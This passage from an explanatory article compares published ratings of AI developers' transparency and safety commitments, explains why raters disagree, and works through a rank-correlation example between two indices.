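If she treats silence as "no", Tidewell ranks first by five points, but Hollin could be far ahead if it has the safeguards it didn't mention. Given that range, she should send Hollin eight questions before she chooses. If Hollin won't answer a prospective customer's questions about weekend cover, that refusal is also relevant to whether she wants it as a supplier.

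Ranks can also make small gaps look large. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI came fourth with 1.17 points and Alibaba Cloud came eighth and last with 0.98, on a scale that runs to 4.3. Letter grades have the same problem. In the summer edition (2026), OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

### What the main ratings measure

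Four ratings apply versions of this procedure to AI developers, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Rating | What it scores | Companies | Method | Highest score | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure | 13 | 100 yes/no indicators | IBM, 95 of 100 | Mean 41 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Promises | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% |
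| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of kept promises | 16 | 30 yes/no indicators | OpenAI, 83% | Mean 53% |
| Future of Life Institute | Disclosure, promises and conduct | 9 | 37 indicators, graded by a panel | Anthropic, 2.66 of 4.3 | Mean 1.27 |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, now in its third edition, scores developers only on what they disclose. A developer gets a point for stating how much energy it used to train a model, whether the amount was large or small. Its questions cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself and what happens after release.

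The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. However, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so harder questions probably explain part of the drop. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

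Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to submit reports. The team scored six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. It left out Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which also declined to take part. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, scores only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. "We will pause" scores higher than "we may consider pausing". One researcher scored three of the four sections and another scored the fourth, on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning and a quotation for every score, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the exact passage.

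A company can avoid a low score in this rating by publishing no framework. Cohere published one and came last with 8%. Mistral promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit, didn't publish it and received no score. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, but an outside scorer would have been better for G42. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the published percentages may already be out of date.

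Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the White House, most of them in 2023. The evidence ends in December 2024, and there doesn't seem to be a newer edition. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The study's summary gives their average score in this area as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The scores it describes for individual companies fit the lower figure.

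Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. Some of them largely don't develop models, so the promise hardly suited them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments name the part of the supply chain they apply to. A company with good security could also score zero if it hadn't published the details.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the only one of the four that grades conduct directly. Its evidence includes results on outside safety benchmarks, lawsuits over alleged harm, and military work. Seven experts review the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know, such as risk assessment or governance. Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averages their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

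The institute admits that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses too little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It tries to be fair to Chinese companies by giving the experts a summary of China's rules, since those companies publish fewer American-style voluntary policies.

None of the four ratings covers firms like Tidewell or Pennant. Among companies that build models, smaller ones have had mixed results. Writer and AI21 Labs, two relatively small developers, came second and third for transparency with scores of 72 and 66, well ahead of Google and OpenAI. Both sell to businesses that build products on their models and may need the details. Wan and colleagues report averages of 46.4 for established companies and 35.6 for start-ups, but the final scores of the companies they list in each group average 41 and 40. They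 also count OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups, so the comparison has little to do with size.

Smaller companies scored lower on meeting their commitments in Wang and colleagues' study. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The members have more staff to write policies, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Either could explain much of the gap, even if the two groups are equally safe.

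### Why raters disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32. The two rankings can both be right because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while other raters also count safety research and model reports.

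Researchers have studied this problem more closely in sustainability ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six major rating agencies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement).

They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something another ignores, explained 38%. Differences in measurement, where two agencies judge the same thing by different indicators, explained 56%. For example, one agency might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in the weight agencies give each category explained the remaining 6%.

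The weight given to each criterion can still decide which firm ranks first. Suppose a rater scores two firms from 0 to 1 on testing before release and on handling incidents. Firm A gets 0.9 for testing and 0.3 for incidents, and firm B gets 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weights (testing / incidents) | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = **0.72** | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = **0.59** |
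| 30 / 70 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = **0.48** | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = **0.71** |

The firms tie when testing has a weight of about 56%. Readers who give testing more weight than that should prefer A, and those who give it less should prefer B. A rater can publish this tipping point along with the ranking, or let readers try different numbers themselves. For example, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies on 42 safety policies and published a spreadsheet in which readers could change the scores and see how the totals changed.

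Differences between raters can reverse the order just as easily. With equal weights, B leads by 0.65 to 0.60. If a second rater gave A 0.5 for incidents instead of 0.3, perhaps because she counted a written plan that the first rater ignored, A would lead by 0.70 to 0.65.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm seemed to influence its scores in particular categories. The same effect could influence the Future of Life Institute's panel. Anthropic leads five of the panel's six areas, which might reflect real strength or a good general reputation, and readers can't tell which from the published averages. Yes/no questions with written rules leave less room for both reputation and expert judgement to affect the scores.

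In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that sustainability raters disagreed more about firms that disclosed more. Disagreement also grew after governments made disclosure compulsory. Raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies.

More disclosure can make reports more useful while causing their ratings to diverge. One likely reason is that raters have little to disagree about when a firm publishes nothing, so they may all give it a low score. If another firm publishes its refusal rate, its reply times and a list of incidents, one rater may focus on the quick replies and another on the incidents. Agreed methods for measuring outcomes would reduce this disagreement more than longer reports would.

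### How far two AI ratings agree

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 transparency index and the summer 2026 safety index, and the table ranks them against each other. The transparency scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI come from the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
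|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n companies and no ties, the formula is:

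ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

Most of that apparent agreement comes from the three leaders. Among the other five companies, re-ranked from 1 to 5, the correlation is only 0.2. With so few companies, a single company can also change the result a lot. Removing DeepSeek raises the correlation for the remaining seven to 0.93.

DeepSeek's position mostly reflects what each index covers. About a third of the transparency index covers data, computing power and other resources for building a model, and DeepSeek disclosed more about computing power than any of the other seven. The safety index has no indicators for data or computing power, but it has a section on safety frameworks, and DeepSeek hasn't published a framework.

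The seven months between the two ratings don't seem to explain much of the disagreement. Seven of the companies also appear in the safety index's winter edition, which came out in the same month as the transparency index. For those seven, the transparency index scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the winter safety scores and 0.75 with the summer ones.

Other pairs of ratings agree far less. Six companies appear in both the transparency index and the study of White House promises, and the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is about −0.26. IBM ranks first of the six in the index and last in the study, so two customers who each saw only one of these ratings could form opposite views of the company.

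### Better disclosure or better paperwork

Ratings have led companies to publish information they had not shared before. When developers were first asked for reports for the transparency index in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights. Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of those disclosures, and they saw little sign that this openness weakened security.

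The safety index has also had some success in getting companies to answer its survey. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five leading companies a win for transparency in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the winter edition. Five companies also replied in 2026, although xAI no longer did.

A rating can also show that a demand is realistic. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company would find it hard to call a safeguard impractical if a competitor had already committed to it.

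One argument against ratings is that companies can raise their scores by writing more. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers, and scores rose by almost ten points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of those replies gave the public new facts, but a firm of six people can't spare someone for weeks of emails and meetings with a rater. If a rating like this covered Tidewell, the company's score might partly depend on how much time its founder had to reply that month.

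A rating based only on documents can also give a company credit that its later conduct doesn't justify. Stelling and colleagues warn that their criteria test whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's written whistleblower policy a reasonably good score, but its panel lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

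The pressure from ratings may also be weakening. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report to the transparency index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. The five Frontier Model Forum members in that index all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little by reaching the top.

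Ratings seem to get more information published, but there is much less evidence that they make products safer. Raters who want to agree with one another also have a reason to favour written policies over outcomes, because policies are easier to score consistently. They could counter this by publishing separate scores for what a firm has written down and for what someone has checked. For example, Tidewell and Hollin might both get full marks for their policies on urgent messages. With their permission, a rater could then send each service a test message at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time the reply.
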